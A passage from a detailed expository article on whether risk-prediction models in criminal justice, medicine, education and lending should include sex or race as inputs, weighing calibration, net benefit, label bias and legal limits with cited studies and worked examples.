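Women also had slightly lower scores on average, entirely because they had shorter criminal records. The PCRA therefore captured part of the difference in risk between the sexes through criminal history, which it was permitted to use, but women and men with the same score still had different risks. Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp recommended interpreting scores separately for women and men, which would correct the risk estimates without changing the tool.

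The *Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment Research Compendium* (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2018) summarizes a study of 34,794 Black and White offenders in which a given PCRA score corresponded to essentially the same probability of a new arrest for both groups. Black offenders had higher average scores, and criminal history accounted for about 69% of the difference. Adding race to the PCRA would therefore change its predictions little. Adding sex would change them more, because men and women with the same score differ in risk.

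A model can include an attribute but weight it incorrectly. The compendium reports that the PCRA overestimated new arrests among people over 40 and underestimated them among people aged 25 or younger, even though it uses age.

COMPAS scores show a similar pattern for sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel plotted the rearrest rates of Broward County defendants against their scores, which run from 1 to 10. Among defendants who scored 7, fewer than 50% of women but more than 60% of men were rearrested within two years. Women who scored 7 were rearrested at about the same rate as men who scored 5, and this difference of about two points held across the range of scores.

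These rearrest rates are too high for both sexes because of a mistake in the data. ProPublica's journalists dropped people from the two-year dataset if they were screened too recently for a full two years of follow-up, but kept those who had already been rearrested. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that this raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake left the pattern by sex much the same, so the comparison between women and men is more reliable than the percentages.

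The corrected data include 1,213 women and 5,003 men. If women also make up about a fifth of the people at a given score, adding sex to the model would move women's risk estimates about four times as far as men's.

More recent analyses reached similar results, but they rely on the same records, so they add less support than the separate federal data on the PCRA. Allen Downey (2025) found that women in Broward County were less likely than men to be rearrested at every level of predicted risk. Melissa Hamilton's study of 6,172 people arrested in the county found that sex predicts reoffending more strongly than other variables commonly used in these tools, according to Research Outreach.

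Some authorities have responded by using sex explicitly. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that Wisconsin uses sex-specific assessments. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant argued that the use of sex in COMPAS violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that a tool ignoring sex "will misclassify both genders" (quoted in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship). The court did not decide whether using sex would violate the right to equal protection. The federal prison system also has a sex-specific tool, PATTERN. Hamilton et al. (*Tailoring to a mandate*, 2022) developed and tested it on 222,970 people released between 2009 and 2015.

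Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that using sex as a predictor could let courts detain fewer people, especially women, with the same benefit to public safety. This assumes that the decision maker may treat a man and a woman with the same record differently, and that rearrest is a good enough measure of reoffending.

### Weighing the errors with net benefit

When adding an attribute lowers a group's sensitivity and raises its specificity, neither rate alone shows whether the group is better off. Net benefit combines the two kinds of error into one number, weighted by the odds at the threshold. At a threshold of 25%, one true positive offsets three false positives.

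Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, give a formula that, with t as the threshold, amounts to:

net benefit = share of people who are true positives − share who are false positives × t / (1 − t)

In the clinic example, at a 25% threshold, the blind model flags 500 of the 1,000 women, of whom 160 are cases and 340 are not. A false alarm counts a third as much as a case at this threshold, so the net benefit per 1,000 women is 160 − 340/3, or about 47. The aware model flags 200 women, of whom 100 are cases, which gives 100 − 100/3, or about 67. Adding sex raises the net benefit by 20, although sensitivity for women falls from 86.5% to 54.1%. The aware model misses 60 more cases but avoids 240 false alarms, which count as much as 80 cases.

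A clinic that keeps the 25% threshold has already accepted missing those 60 cases in exchange for fewer false alarms. It could reasonably decide that this is too many cases to miss, but that would mean it values finding one case more than avoiding four false alarms. Its threshold should then be below 20%, and both models would flag the women.

Khor and colleagues used standardized net benefit, which divides net benefit by the base rate so that a perfect model scores 100%. Their results at the 5% threshold were mixed.

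| Patients | Race-neutral | Race-sensitive | Everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65.4% | 64.6% | 59.8% |
| White | 62.7% | 60.4% | 50.5% |
| Hispanic | 65.2% | 66.2% | 67.5% |
| Black | 72.5% | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 65.7% | 67.5% | 62.3% |

Including race reduced the net benefit for White and Black patients and increased it for the other two groups. With the right threshold, an ideal model that includes race would do at least as well in every group as the model without it, so the losses must come from errors in the fitted model or from chance.

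The White patients who lost flags show how this can happen. On balance, about 10 patients with a recurrence and 100 without one were no longer flagged. About 9% of them had a recurrence, well above the 5% threshold, so it was correct to flag them as a group, as the race-neutral model did. About 48 more Black patients were flagged, but only about one of them had a recurrence. A few recurrences either way could reverse these results, and the published table gives no confidence intervals for net benefit.

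For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone closely would have had a higher net benefit than using either model. Among those the race-neutral model did not flag, 6.4% had a recurrence, which is above the 5% threshold for flagging. With race included, the figure was 6.1%, also above the threshold. The uncertainty is again large, but including race did not make the model clearly useful for this group at this threshold.

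### How much the changed decisions matter

Coots and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a race-aware model by the decisions it changes and the benefit of those changes, rather than by accuracy alone. They applied this standard to three medical decisions: prescribing statins at a 7.5% risk of cardiovascular disease, prescribing preventive drugs at a 1.67% risk of breast cancer, and offering a scan at a 2% risk of lung cancer.

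Without race, the predictions were badly calibrated for some groups. They underestimated the risk of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer for Black people, and overestimated the risk of breast and lung cancer for Asian people and of lung cancer for Hispanic people. Even so, the race-aware and race-unaware models led to the same decision for 98% of people for cardiovascular disease, 97% for breast cancer and 95% for lung cancer, because most people's risks were too far from the threshold for the change in score to matter.

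The benefit was also small for people whose decisions did change. Coots and colleagues set the benefit of treating or screening someone who has the disease at 1, before subtracting the cost of the intervention. If the threshold is chosen correctly, the cost equals the threshold, so the expected gain from intervening is:

expected gain = person's risk − threshold

Someone with an 8.5% risk of cardiovascular disease gains only 0.01 from being offered a statin at a 7.5% threshold. If the race-unaware model estimates that person's risk at 7%, they would not be offered the statin and would lose that 0.01. Someone whose risk is exactly 7.5% would be equally well off with or without the offer. Decisions change most often for people near the threshold, and those changes affect people the least.

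Across all patients, race-aware predictions increased net benefit over race-unaware predictions by 2.0 per 10,000 people for cardiovascular disease, 0.49 for breast cancer and 1.76 for lung cancer. The largest gain for any racial or ethnic group was 17 per 10,000. By comparison, the race-unaware model increased net benefit by 388, 11 and 158 per 10,000, respectively, over treating or screening nobody.

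The gains are larger when treatment is scarce. If there were only enough statins for the quarter of people at highest risk, the treatment threshold would be about a 12% risk of cardiovascular disease. Many people below it would still benefit from treatment, so those wrongly passed over would lose more. In this scenario, race-aware predictions would raise net benefit for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from the 533 per 10,000 that the race-unaware model provides. A developer therefore needs to know whether the threshold marks the point where treatment stops being worthwhile or where the supply runs out.

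The emergency department study partly fits this pattern. Adding race changed few decisions overall, and about half of the Black patients' visits that were no longer flagged had ended in admission. If a missed admission and a false alarm are equally bad, the appropriate threshold is 50%, and adding race gains only about 40 correct predictions in 25,073 visits. If missing an admission is much worse, adding race is a loss. The 10-point fall in sensitivity is real in both cases, but its importance depends on what the hospital would do with the flags.

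Coots and colleagues' results are limited because they calculated the benefits of both models by assuming that the race-aware predictions were correct, so the race-aware model could not do worse than the other. Khor and colleagues compared their models with recorded outcomes, and the race-aware one did worse in two groups. Coots and colleagues also used one threshold for each disease, and they note that more decisions could change if doctors used several thresholds to separate low, medium and high risk.

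### When the recorded outcome is wrong

All of these calculations assume that the records correctly show who had the outcome. If the records are less accurate for one group, a problem called label bias, adding the attribute can make a model better at predicting the records but worse at predicting the actual outcomes.

If doctors in the clinic had diagnosed only half of the cases among women with middle test results, the records would still show a risk of 20% for these women, but their true risk would be 40%, the same as men's. The blind model's score of 30% would be closer to the truth than the aware model's 20%. At the 25% threshold, adding sex would still remove the flags from all 300 women. This would raise net benefit by 20 per 1,000 women according to the records, but would actually reduce it by 60, because the model would miss 120 cases while avoiding 180 false alarms. The aware model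 would be perfectly calibrated to the records for each sex, so an auditor who used only those records could not discover the mistake.

Hospital admission is especially open to this problem because it is a decision. Licoppe and colleagues note that it can depend on insurance, housing, doctors' biases and the patient's wishes, as well as on how ill the patient is. If Black and Hispanic patients in Boston were less seriously ill in ways that the inputs didn't show, the lower scores were more accurate estimates of their need for a bed. If doctors instead sent home some who should have stayed, the lower scores repeated that mistake. The admission records can't show which explanation is right, but evidence about what happened to patients after they went home would help.

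Withholding race does not remove the problem, because the model without race was trained on the same admission decisions, and its other inputs could still carry some of the bias in those decisions. Licoppe and colleagues advise against including race in models of this kind without first examining its effect, and suggest that race may be more useful for checking a model than for making predictions.

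Arrest is also partly a decision, since it depends on where and how the police work as well as on what people do. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) distinguish the true outcome, such as committing a crime, from the recorded outcome that stands in for it, such as an arrest. They show that adding an input does harm if, among people with the same other inputs, it is positively correlated with one outcome and negatively correlated with the other. The developer should leave such an input out.

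The main example is a person's neighborhood. Suppose the police patrol one neighborhood more heavily than another. People there will have more arrests on their records for the same behavior. If two people have the same arrest record, the one from the heavily patrolled neighborhood has therefore probably committed fewer crimes. But that person may be more likely to be arrested again, because the patrols continue. A model trained to predict arrests would then raise this person's risk score when it should lower it. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) restates the result in terms of squared error, showing that leaving out such an input brings predictions closer, on average, to the true outcome.

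The rule is hard to apply because the developer must know how the input relates to an outcome that nobody has recorded. It also doesn't exclude every input affected by label bias. It doesn't settle whether to include an input that is related to the true outcome in the same direction as to the recorded one, but less strongly. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) adds that using arrests in place of crimes can bias the evaluation of a risk tool as well as its predictions.

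The difference between women and men in the PCRA data could have the same weakness. If the police are less likely to arrest a woman than a man for the same offense, part of the difference in arrests does not reflect behavior. Corbett-Davies and Goel say that developers often try to reduce label bias by predicting violent offenses, for which arrests are thought to be a more reliable record. In the PCRA data, the gap between the sexes was larger for violent arrests than for all arrests, which makes it less likely that unequal policing explains the whole gap. However, the belief that violent arrests are more reliable comes largely from concerns about race and may not hold equally well for sex.

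Cancer recurrence is closer to the outcome of interest than admission or arrest, but it may still be misidentified. Khor and colleagues inferred it from diagnosis codes and patterns of health care use, a method that earlier studies had validated. A patient who received little follow-up care could have had a recurrence that never appeared in the records. Khor and colleagues acknowledge that such errors could affect the comparison between groups by an unknown amount and in an unknown direction.

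## Why adding sex or race often leaves accuracy unchanged

Developers often find that a model predicts about as well without sex or race as with it. Sometimes the attribute is redundant because the other inputs already provide the same predictive information. In other cases it adds information, but the usual accuracy measures barely change. Studies of students and borrowers include examples of both, and two tests help distinguish them.

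### Two kinds of redundancy

An attribute adds nothing if the other inputs identify each person's group, or if people with the same other inputs have the same risk whatever their group. Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, give an example of each from schools. Suppose the government gives a special cheese to every student in poverty and to nobody else. Receiving the cheese would be a perfect proxy for poverty, so adding poverty to a model that already included the cheese would not change its predictions. Baker and colleagues call absence from school a mediating variable. Poverty can cause absences, and absences make any student more likely to drop out. If poverty affected dropout only through absences, poor and better-off students with the same attendance would have the same risk, and adding poverty would again make no difference.

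If a school removes poverty from its predictive model but keeps a variable that merely stands in for it, the model still scores students on poverty. Attendance is different because the school can help students change it.

Most attributes are only partly redundant. With two groups and ideal models, the benefit of adding the attribute depends on both kinds of redundancy:

reduction in mean squared error = average over all people of p(x) × (1 − p(x)) × (risk gap at x)²

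The squared error is the squared difference between a person's score and their outcome, which is 1 for a case and 0 for a non-case. As before, p(x) is one group's share of the people with inputs x.

Even an informative attribute may improve accuracy only slightly, because the formula squares the risk gap. In the clinic example, adding sex means that 300 of the 1,000 women are no longer flagged at the 25% threshold, but it reduces the mean squared error by less than 4%, from 0.1457 to 0.1404.

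### Testing for each kind

The first test is to train a model that predicts the attribute from the other inputs. If this model predicts poorly, proxies can't explain why the attribute adds little. The second test is to compare the groups' outcomes at equal inputs, for example whether women and men with the same score from a model that excludes sex have the predicted outcome equally often.

In the clinic, a model predicting sex from the test result would have an AUC of 0.5, and the second test would detect the risk gap. Suppose the clinic also records whether each patient is tall. At every test result, 90% of the men and 10% of the women are tall, and height has no effect on the disease. The AUC for predicting sex rises to 0.90. The blind score for a middle result becomes 38% for tall patients and 22% for short ones, so at the 25% threshold most women with middle results are no longer flagged,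 even though the model never receives their sex.

Adding sex to this model reduces the mean squared error by only 0.0019, about a third of the earlier reduction. But it also removes the flags from 30 tall women with middle results and flags 30 short men instead. So an attribute that is easy to predict can still change decisions.

Using the overall relation between the attribute and the outcome in place of the second test can be misleading. For example, women might drop out of college less often than men because they get better grades, but more often than men with the same grades. These two effects could even cancel out, so that women and men drop out at the same overall rate even though adding sex would improve the predictions.

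### Dropout from college

*Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (Yu, Lee and Kizilcec, 2021) used records of 93,457 residential and 24,198 online students at a large American public university to predict which students would not return a year after enrolling. The models used data such as high school grades, major and first-term results. The aware models also received four protected attributes: gender, first-generation college status, high financial need, and underrepresented minority status, defined as neither Asian nor White.

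Yu and colleagues trained the models on earlier cohorts and tested them on students who enrolled in fall 2018. They set the threshold so that the share of students flagged would match past dropout rates. The results below are for gradient boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees.

| | Online, aware | Online, blind | Residential, aware | Residential, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
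| Accuracy | 75.8% | 75.6% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Sensitivity | 67.3% | 67.1% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Specificity | 82.4% | 82.3% | 89.1% | 89.1% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and logistic regression gave similar results. Accuracy is not very informative for the residential students, because a model predicting that everyone would return would be right 83.1% of the time.

Yu and colleagues compared accuracy, sensitivity and specificity between groups. The residential models had gaps for all four attributes, especially in sensitivity. Adding the attributes did not clearly widen or narrow the gaps in either setting, and the confidence intervals for the models with and without them overlapped heavily.

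Gender, minority status, family education and financial need, including all their combinations, predicted dropout with an R² of only 0.006, where 0 means no help and 1 means perfect prediction. When each attribute was predicted from the model's other inputs, only gender was noticeably predictable, with an R² of 0.159 for online students and 0.187 for residential students. Proxies therefore can't explain why the other three attributes added so little.

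The first of these checks, the simpler one, can mislead, and the students' rankings suggest that it missed something. When Yu and colleagues ranked the 6,939 online students in the test set by predicted risk, adding the attributes moved women up by 51 places on average and men down by 88. Women dropped out less often overall (41% against 50% for men), but they probably had a somewhat higher risk than men with the same grades and other inputs. Similarly, students with low financial need moved up by 105 places and those with high need moved down by 60, although low-need students dropped out less often.

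These shifts are small. The difference between women and men is 2% of the list, too little to move many students across the threshold. The attributes were nearly redundant at this university, mainly because students with the same other inputs had similar risk across groups.

In *Should Learning Analytics Models Include Sensitive Attributes?*, Deho, Joksimovic and colleagues (2023) also found that including or excluding protected attributes had only a marginal effect on performance and fairness. They used three years of data from one program at a large Australian university. They explain that an attribute makes a difference if it is both correlated with the outcome and an important input to the model.

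### Dropout from high school

Pan and Zhang repeated the comparison in *Examining the Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting High School Dropouts*, using a national survey of American ninth graders. Of 17,332 students, 2,714 had dropped out at some point. The inputs came from the start of ninth grade and included math scores, family background, engagement with school and expectations for the future. The aware models also used gender and race. Pan and Zhang tested five kinds of model on a fifth of the students, with a threshold of 50%.

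| Model | AUC, aware | AUC, blind | Sensitivity, aware | Sensitivity, blind | Specificity, aware | Specificity, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.713 | 0.744 | 49.0% | 60.4% | 78.1% | 75.3% |
| Random forest | 0.764 | 0.765 | 37.4% | 40.1% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| Boosted trees | 0.758 | 0.752 | 48.6% | 47.9% | 84.4% | 83.7% |
| Support vector machine | 0.788 | 0.789 | 71.1% | 71.6% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
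| Neural network | 0.786 | 0.787 | 72.4% | 73.7% | 71.5% | 69.6% |

Only logistic regression changed notably, and it got worse with gender and race as inputs. Two extra inputs should do almost no harm to a model trained on nearly 14,000 students. Pan and Zhang had added artificial dropouts to its training data by blending the records of real dropouts, and this may have distorted the weights on gender and race. However, the random forest and boosted trees were also trained with artificial dropouts and did not get much worse, so the cause is unclear.

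The fairness results varied with the model and the threshold. Pan and Zhang checked whether a model flagged two groups at different rates after accounting for family background, eighth-grade math and engagement. When the neural network included the protected attributes, it showed no gender difference at any threshold they tested, but it flagged Black and White students at different rates at thresholds below about 51%. When it excluded them, the racial differences almost disappeared, but a gender difference appeared at thresholds from about 48% to 63%.

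This check compares how often the model flags Black and White students with the same background, math results and engagement, without using data on who actually dropped out. If those students' dropout risks do differ by race, an accurate model will fail the check. A failure therefore shows that the model treats the groups differently, but not that its predictions are wrong for either.

### Should schools use demographic predictors?

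Yu and colleagues recommend including the attributes even though doing so hardly affects performance. They argue that including the attributes moved groups with higher dropout rates down the risk ranking, which works slightly against existing inequality. They also say that leaving the attributes out can reflect a "colorblind" ideology that helps maintain the status quo.

Whether the change in ranking helps disadvantaged students depends on how the university uses the ranking. If a high ranking leads staff to expect less of a student, moving down helps that student. But Yu and colleagues designed their models to find students who need support. If the university helps those at the top of the list, students with high financial need become less likely to get help when they move down.

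Baker and colleagues recommend using demographic data to check models, not to make predictions. They agree that a model without race can make dropout look like the student's own fault, but note that a model with race can lead teachers to blame the student's culture or family. A school that regularly checks its model's errors by race is also still paying attention to race.

Their main practical objection is that staff can act on poor attendance but can't change a student's race, and usually can't house a homeless student. They also worry, less convincingly, that adding homelessness would hide the role of attendance, because the two are correlated. In a model without homelessness, the estimated effect of attendance includes some of the harm that homelessness does in other ways, so a school using the model could overestimate what better attendance would achieve. And if an attribute barely changes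 the predictions, as at Yu and colleagues' university, it can't have taken much predictive weight from other variables. The concern is more serious for some commercial models, in which a single demographic variable accounts for more than a quarter of the predictive power. With such a model, a student who is failing classes could get a reassuring score because they belong to a low-risk group.

Baker and colleagues' argument is stronger when the recorded outcome is itself biased. In one study, race improved predictions of course grades among students with the same assignment grades and participation. Baker and colleagues suspect that instructors graded some students unfairly. If so, the model's warnings to instructors would reflect the effects of the instructors' own bias. This concern applies less to dropout, because the record that a student left is correct even though unfair treatment may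 have driven the student to leave.

Another objection is that demographic categories are crude. In Seattle, for example, nearly 40% of students recorded as Black speak a language other than English at home. This is a good reason not to assume that a group's average describes each member, but a model without the attribute averages over an even more varied set of people. Crude categories do more harm if adding an attribute leads the model to drop an input that helps it predict outcomes for another group. Baker and colleagues imagine a model that drops disciplinary records once it has an indicator for African American students. The model then becomes less accurate for Native American students, who are too few to have their own indicator.

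When people with the same other inputs have nearly the same risk regardless of sex or race, adding the attribute barely changes the model's predictions, and the stronger reason to collect it is to check the model's errors by group. When a large difference in risk remains, whether to include the attribute depends on how biased the labels are and whether being flagged helps or harms the person, as in medicine and criminal justice.

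### Car loans with and without sex

Adding sex to a credit model can change who gets a loan without changing the model's accuracy. Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, studied 79,386 car loans that a European bank issued between 2003 and 2009. Women were 27% of the borrowers. A loan counted as bad if the customer missed two monthly payments in a row, which happened with 1.30% of women's loans and 1.82% of men's.

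Andreeva and Matuszyk fitted a logistic regression with sex and 11 other inputs, such as income, marital status and the age of the car. Sex was highly statistically significant. Women's odds of a bad loan were 29% lower than men's overall, and 37% lower than those of men with the same other inputs. On the second test, sex is clearly not redundant. The other inputs make women look slightly riskier than they are.

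Removing sex nevertheless lowered the AUC in the test sample only from 0.8901 to 0.8898. Sex shifts the log-odds by 0.46, while a car more than four years old shifts them by 2.5 and being single instead of married by 1.5. Because other inputs create much larger differences between loans, sex rarely changes whether a bad loan ranks above a good one.

The error rates changed more than accuracy did. The next table shows whom each model would reject in the test sample if the bank used the average predicted risk as its threshold. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

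| Test sample | Rejected, model with sex | Rejected, model without sex |
|---|---|---|
| Women with good loans (4,186) | 517 (12.4%) | 681 (16.3%) |
| Women with bad loans (55) | 34 (61.8%) | 35 (63.6%) |
| Men with good loans (11,424) | 1,871 (16.4%) | 1,728 (15.1%) |
| Men with bad loans (212) | 178 (84.0%) | 174 (82.1%) |

Without sex as an input, the model rejects 164 more women who would have repaid and only one more who would not have. It approves 143 more men who would have repaid and four more who would not have. The false positive rate changes about three times as much for women as for men, as expected when women are just over a quarter of the borrowers. Across both sexes, the changes nearly cancel out, and the number of people wrongly rejected rises only from 2,388 to 2,409.

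Andreeva and Matuszyk looked at acceptance rates only for unmarried customers, because in married couples the husband usually applies. If the bank rejected 60% of them, removing sex from the model would lower women's acceptance rate from 55% to 46% and raise men's from 29% to 35%. These figures come from simulations on people who had already received loans, so the effect among all applicants could differ.

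Andreeva and Matuszyk say that accuracy held up because other inputs acted as proxies for sex. They found that sex was directly linked to marital status, income and occupation, and they tested what would happen if a regulator banned those as well.

| Other inputs | AUC with sex | AUC without sex |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 0.8901 | 0.8898 |
| Without marital status, income and occupation | 0.8809 | 0.8813 |
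| Also without number of children | 0.8785 | 0.8789 |

Removing the three linked inputs lowered the AUC by about 0.009, a small but statistically significant loss. Adding sex back did not recover any of that loss, as it should have if the inputs had mattered mainly as stand-ins for sex, so they seem to matter mostly in their own right. The better explanation for the unchanged AUC is that it is insensitive to a shift of this size.

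Sex and race can improve risk estimates even when a lender has extensive data. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses the repayment records of 79,251 loans from 2019 and every input that a large American online platform used to assess their risk. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that the platform charged women too much for their risk. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The platform kept its risk scores private, so the researchers trained their own model on the same inputs, without race or gender. It overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk, and including race and gender would correct both errors. The researchers inferred race and gender from information such as names, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

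### The law on credit and insurance

American lenders generally can't make that correction. Coots and colleagues explain that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lending decisions based on race or sex, and that courts have also applied it to some neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group and aren't justified by creditworthiness. Lenders outside the mortgage market generally can't collect these attributes either. In the European Union, a 2004 directive requires equal treatment of women and men in access to goods and services. According to Andreeva and Matuszyk, it originally let insurers and related financial services use sex if accurate statistics justified doing so, but the European Court of Justice struck down that exception in March 2011. Insurers had warned that women, who are safer drivers, would pay more for car insurance. A later study found that men's and women's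 premiums still differed because insurers could use facts correlated with sex, such as occupation. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, EU countries let lenders collect gender but not use it to score applicants, while Singapore allows both.

### When a ban changes the rest of the model

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) simulated these three legal regimes in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, using data on more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, an international online lender. Women were a minority of the borrowers and, other things being equal, were more likely than men to repay.

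Banning the use of gender made discrimination nearly 2.8 times as large and reduced profit by about 0.25%, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Discrimination was measured as the gap between men and women in positive predictive value, here the share of approved applicants who repay. If a model overestimates women's risk, it approves only the safest women, who then repay more often than the approved men. Like a gap in error rates, this gap can arise even when the scores are accurate. The ratio also doesn't show how large the original gap was. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias* describes a simulation in which allowing gender reduced women's rejection rate by 30% to 50% and left men's unchanged.

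In the logistic regressions, the harm occurred because the remaining weights absorbed part of the effect of gender, as in the car loan study. In the machine learning models, Kelley and colleagues traced the harm to earlier steps in building the model, including feature engineering (creating new inputs from the raw data) and feature selection (choosing which inputs to keep). Without gender, developers can't create inputs that combine it with other facts, and they may discard inputs that are useful only in combination with it.

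Suppose an input raises women's risk of default by 4 points and lowers men's by 1 point, and 20% of borrowers are women. Its average effect across all borrowers is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0. A developer without access to gender would see no relation between the input and default, and might drop it. The model would then miss a 4-point difference in risk among women but only a 1-point difference among men. An earlier paper by Kelley and Ovchinnikov, summarized in *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (2021), found that inputs relying on gender were on average 19 times as important for women as for men.

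*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) found a different result when it tested models for gender discrimination in a set of retail loans. The tests detected unfairness when a model used gender, but most models passed once gender was removed. The settings that control how an algorithm learns also strongly affected the results. Banning the use of gender therefore doesn't always increase discrimination, although a test with too few borrowers can miss a real gap.

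Kelley and colleagues also tried replacing gender with a guess based on the applicant's other data. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the guesses were up to 91% accurate, reduced discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. An ideal blind model would gain nothing from such a guess, because it already makes the best possible use of the same data. The improvement therefore shows that the blind models in the study were not using all the information in their inputs. A developer who finds that gender is easy to predict from the other inputs can't assume that a blind model has made full use of them. The 91% is less impressive given that guessing "man" every time would be 80% accurate if 80% of borrowers are men, which is the global average INSEAD Knowledge gives.

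## When a group does worse with its own attribute included

Some groups get worse predictions when a model includes their sex, age or race. A common argument for including a protected attribute is that more information can't hurt, because a model can ignore an input that doesn't help. This is true for every group, as well as on average, if the risk estimates are correct and everyone agrees on how harmful each kind of error is. But estimates from real data are never exactly correct.

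### Correct risks and an agreed cost

Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed case cost c. For a person whose true risk is r:

expected cost of flagging = 1 − r

expected cost of not flagging = c × r

If missing a case is c times as bad as a false alarm, flagging someone with true risk r has the lower expected loss when r is above 1 / (1 + c). A threshold of 25% corresponds to c = 3. The ideal aware model returns the true risk for each combination of inputs and group, so applying the threshold to it gives everyone the decision with the lower expected loss. A blind model gives the same decision to everyone with the same inputs, which may be the worse decision for some of them. Within any group, the aware model's total expected loss therefore can't be higher than the blind model's.

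The clinic example has these costs at the 25% threshold:

| Patients | Model | Missed cases | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Blind | 25 | 340 | 415 |
| Women | Aware | 85 | 100 | 355 |
| Men | Either | 50 | 240 | 390 |

Adding sex to the model lowers women's loss by 60, even though it also lowers their sensitivity by 32 percentage points. This is the same improvement as the earlier gain of 20 in net benefit, expressed in units that count each case as 3.

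This result depends on the agreed weight of a missed case relative to a false alarm. If a missed case were really as bad for women as five false alarms and the clinic kept its 25% threshold, women's weighted errors would total 465 with the blind model and 525 with the aware one.

Decision-makers and the people subject to their decisions may also want different things. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, call a prediction "polar" if the person wants a particular answer whatever their true risk, as loan applicants and defendants do. A prediction about whether to take a statin is non-polar, because an accurate estimate helps the patient choose. Suppose the clinic were a court that detained everyone it flagged at a 35% risk threshold. Adding sex to the model would lead it to detain 300 more men, including 180 non-cases. The court's expected loss would fall, but all 300 men would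 be better off with the blind model.

### Does leaving out the attribute make a model less fair?

Danesi and colleagues argue that removing sensitive variables can make a model less fair as well as less accurate. They start from a model trained on all the variables, which has the smallest error, so a model trained on fewer is suboptimal. This smaller model could be less fair than the full one, equally fair, or fairer. Because the full model is at least as fair in two of these three cases, they conclude that it is usually preferable.

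This conclusion doesn't follow, because counting the possible cases doesn't show how often each occurs. The smaller model is also at least as fair in two of the three cases, so the count is no reason to prefer the full model.

The model with the smallest overall error can still divide its errors unequally between groups. At the clinic's 25% threshold, the gap in sensitivity between women and men is 3 points for the blind model and 30 points for the aware one. The blind model flags half of each sex, while the aware model flags 20% of women and 50% of men. Removing sex makes the model fairer if fairness means equal sensitivity or equal flagging rates, but less fair if it means calibration within each sex or the lowest cost for each sex.

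Danesi and colleagues also suggest that if the smaller model is fairer, the developer can keep the full model but use the smaller model's predictions for the people whom the full model treats unfairly. They show that this raises the mean squared error by only a limited amount. The developer has to know who those people are, which is a good reason to record the attribute, but it doesn't show that the model should use the attribute for everyone. In the clinic, using blind scores for the women with middle results would just restore the blind model's decisions.

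UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infections in young children, became fairer by one measure without race as an input. According to Anderson and colleagues, a 2020 analysis found that removing race narrowed the gap in sensitivity between racial groups and hardly changed the number of infections diagnosed. The 2022 version, which dropped race and added two other inputs, also had significantly more equal sensitivity than the original.

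Anderson and colleagues then compared the original and 2022 versions by expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They based the values on what an insurer or patient might pay for care. Expected utility was 0.9504 with race and 0.9499 without it, an insignificant difference. The gap in expected utility between Black and other children shrank from 0.015 to 0.007, but this change could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). As far as this method could measure, patients' outcomes were about the same with either version.

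### How fitted models break the guarantee

A logistic regression without interaction terms gives an input the same weight in every group, even if that input predicts the outcome better in one group than in another. Including the protected attribute can partly compensate by shifting the scores of a whole group, but this can harm members whose scores were right without it.

Suppose a test predicts a disease in men but not in women. The next table shows the true risks and the scores from two logistic regressions, with 100 patients in each row.

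| Patients | True risk | Blind score | Aware score, no interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, negative test | 20% | 20% | 9% |
| Women, positive test | 20% | 50% | 31% |
| Men, negative test | 20% | 20% | 31% |
| Men, positive test | 80% | 50% | 69% |

Men have a higher risk than women only among people who test positive, but the aware model adds the same constant for every man. At a 25% threshold, it therefore flags the men who test negative, whom the blind model correctly leaves unflagged. This prevents 20 missed cases but causes 80 false alarms. With each missed case counted as three false alarms, men's total loss rises from 80 to 100, while women's decisions stay the same. Adding sex makes the decisions worse for men even though it brings the scores closer to the true risks on average. The aware scores are all wrong by 11 points, while half of the blind scores are exactly right and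 the other half are wrong by 30 points.

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, describe several ways this kind of harm can happen. One involves two attributes whose effects aren't additive. In their example, 25 young men and 25 older women are all cases, while 24 young women and 27 older men are all non-cases. A blind model with no other useful inputs predicts that nobody is a case and makes 50 errors.

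An aware model without interactions starts from a score for older men, adds one amount for being young and another for being female, and predicts a case if the total is above zero. Older men are non-cases, so their score must be negative. To classify young men and older women correctly, each added amount must be large enough on its own to bring the score above zero. Young women receive both amounts, so the model predicts that they are cases too. Total errors fall from 50 to 24, but the model now misclassifies all 24 young women, whom the blind model always classified correctly.

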